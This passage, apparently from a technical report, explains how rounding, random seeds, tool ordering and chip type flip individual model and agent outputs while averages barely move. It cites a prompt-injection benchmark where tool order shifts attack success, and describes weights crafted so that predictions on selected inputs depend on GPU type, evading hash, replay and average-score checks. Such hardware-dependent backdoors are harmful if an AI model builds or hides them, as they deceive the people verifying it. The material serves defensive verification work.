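But gains and losses can cancel in an average. If 10 of 100 applicants go from approved to rejected and another 10 go from rejected to approved, the approval rate stays the same, but 20 people get a different decision. Researchers therefore also count flips, which are answers that change even when accuracy does not. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) credits this measure to Dutta and colleagues.

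Caching made a few correct answers incorrect in Verma's tests. When someone relies on a single answer for a high-stakes decision, improvements in other answers don't make up for an error in that one. Verma warns against assuming that such changes are acceptable in every application.

The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is that a small difference will change one of its actions. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a different action, the chance of at least one different action is 39% over 50 steps and 63% over 100. Some of those actions will still lead to the same result, but deleting a file or completing a payment may not.

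In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) used a benchmark in which an attacker tries to trick an agent into calling a harmful tool. Changing only a random seed in Python, which affected the order of the agent's tools, changed up to 17% of an agent's individual results, but the overall rate of successful attacks changed by at most 5 percentage points.

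The cause there was the order of the tools in the prompt, not rounding, but the lesson applies to both. When Bounite and Iklassov reversed the sort order of the tools, the success rate rose by as much as 19 points. With the seed fixed, every rerun gave identical results, so a repeatability check would not have revealed the problem. A counterpart that can choose details like tool order, and report only the run it likes, can also move the average.

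Near-ties are the third case in which rounding differences are not harmless. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports that the errors built up in a model's layers do not tend to push toward a different token, so whether the token changes depends mostly on the decision margin, the gap between the top two tokens' scores. Small margins are rare in ordinary text, but bargaining tends to produce them. A buyer looking for the lowest price a seller's agent will accept is looking for the point where accepting and refusing are nearly tied, which is where a rounding difference is most likely to change the agent's answer.

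A wide margin protects some kinds of model less than others. AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures by generating several candidates and ranking them. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) found that moving it to a different type of chip, with the same seed, changed the top-ranked candidate in 18.0% to 22.3% of predictions. Between two generations of Google's TPUs, the top candidate changed in 54 predictions, and the leading candidate's margin was at or above the median in 14 of them. A party should measure how much its own model's scores shift before relying on wide margins.

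### Weights made to exploit the differences

The variation described so far is accidental. Ordinary rounding errors aren't aimed at any particular input, which is one reason they largely cancel in an average. But someone who prepares the weights can choose the inputs on which the differences matter.

Möller and colleagues built image classifiers whose predictions for selected images depend on the type of GPU used. Pape and colleagues cite security studies that exploit similar platform differences in language models.

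Average scores are unlikely to reveal tampering that changes a model's behavior on very few inputs. A matching hash doesn't help if the published file had already been tampered with. Exact replay on the same type of GPU would also pass, since the server did compute what those weights specify. None of these three checks shows that the weights are trustworthy, so a counterpart also needs to know who produced the file and who could have altered it before its hash was published.

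The most effective defense that Möller and colleagues tested was brief fine-tuning on clean data, which changes the weights and therefore the hash. A party that uses this defense can no longer show that it runs the original file. It must publish a new hash with the original hash and a record of the fine-tuning. Its counterparts must then either trust that record or repeat the fine-tuning themselves.
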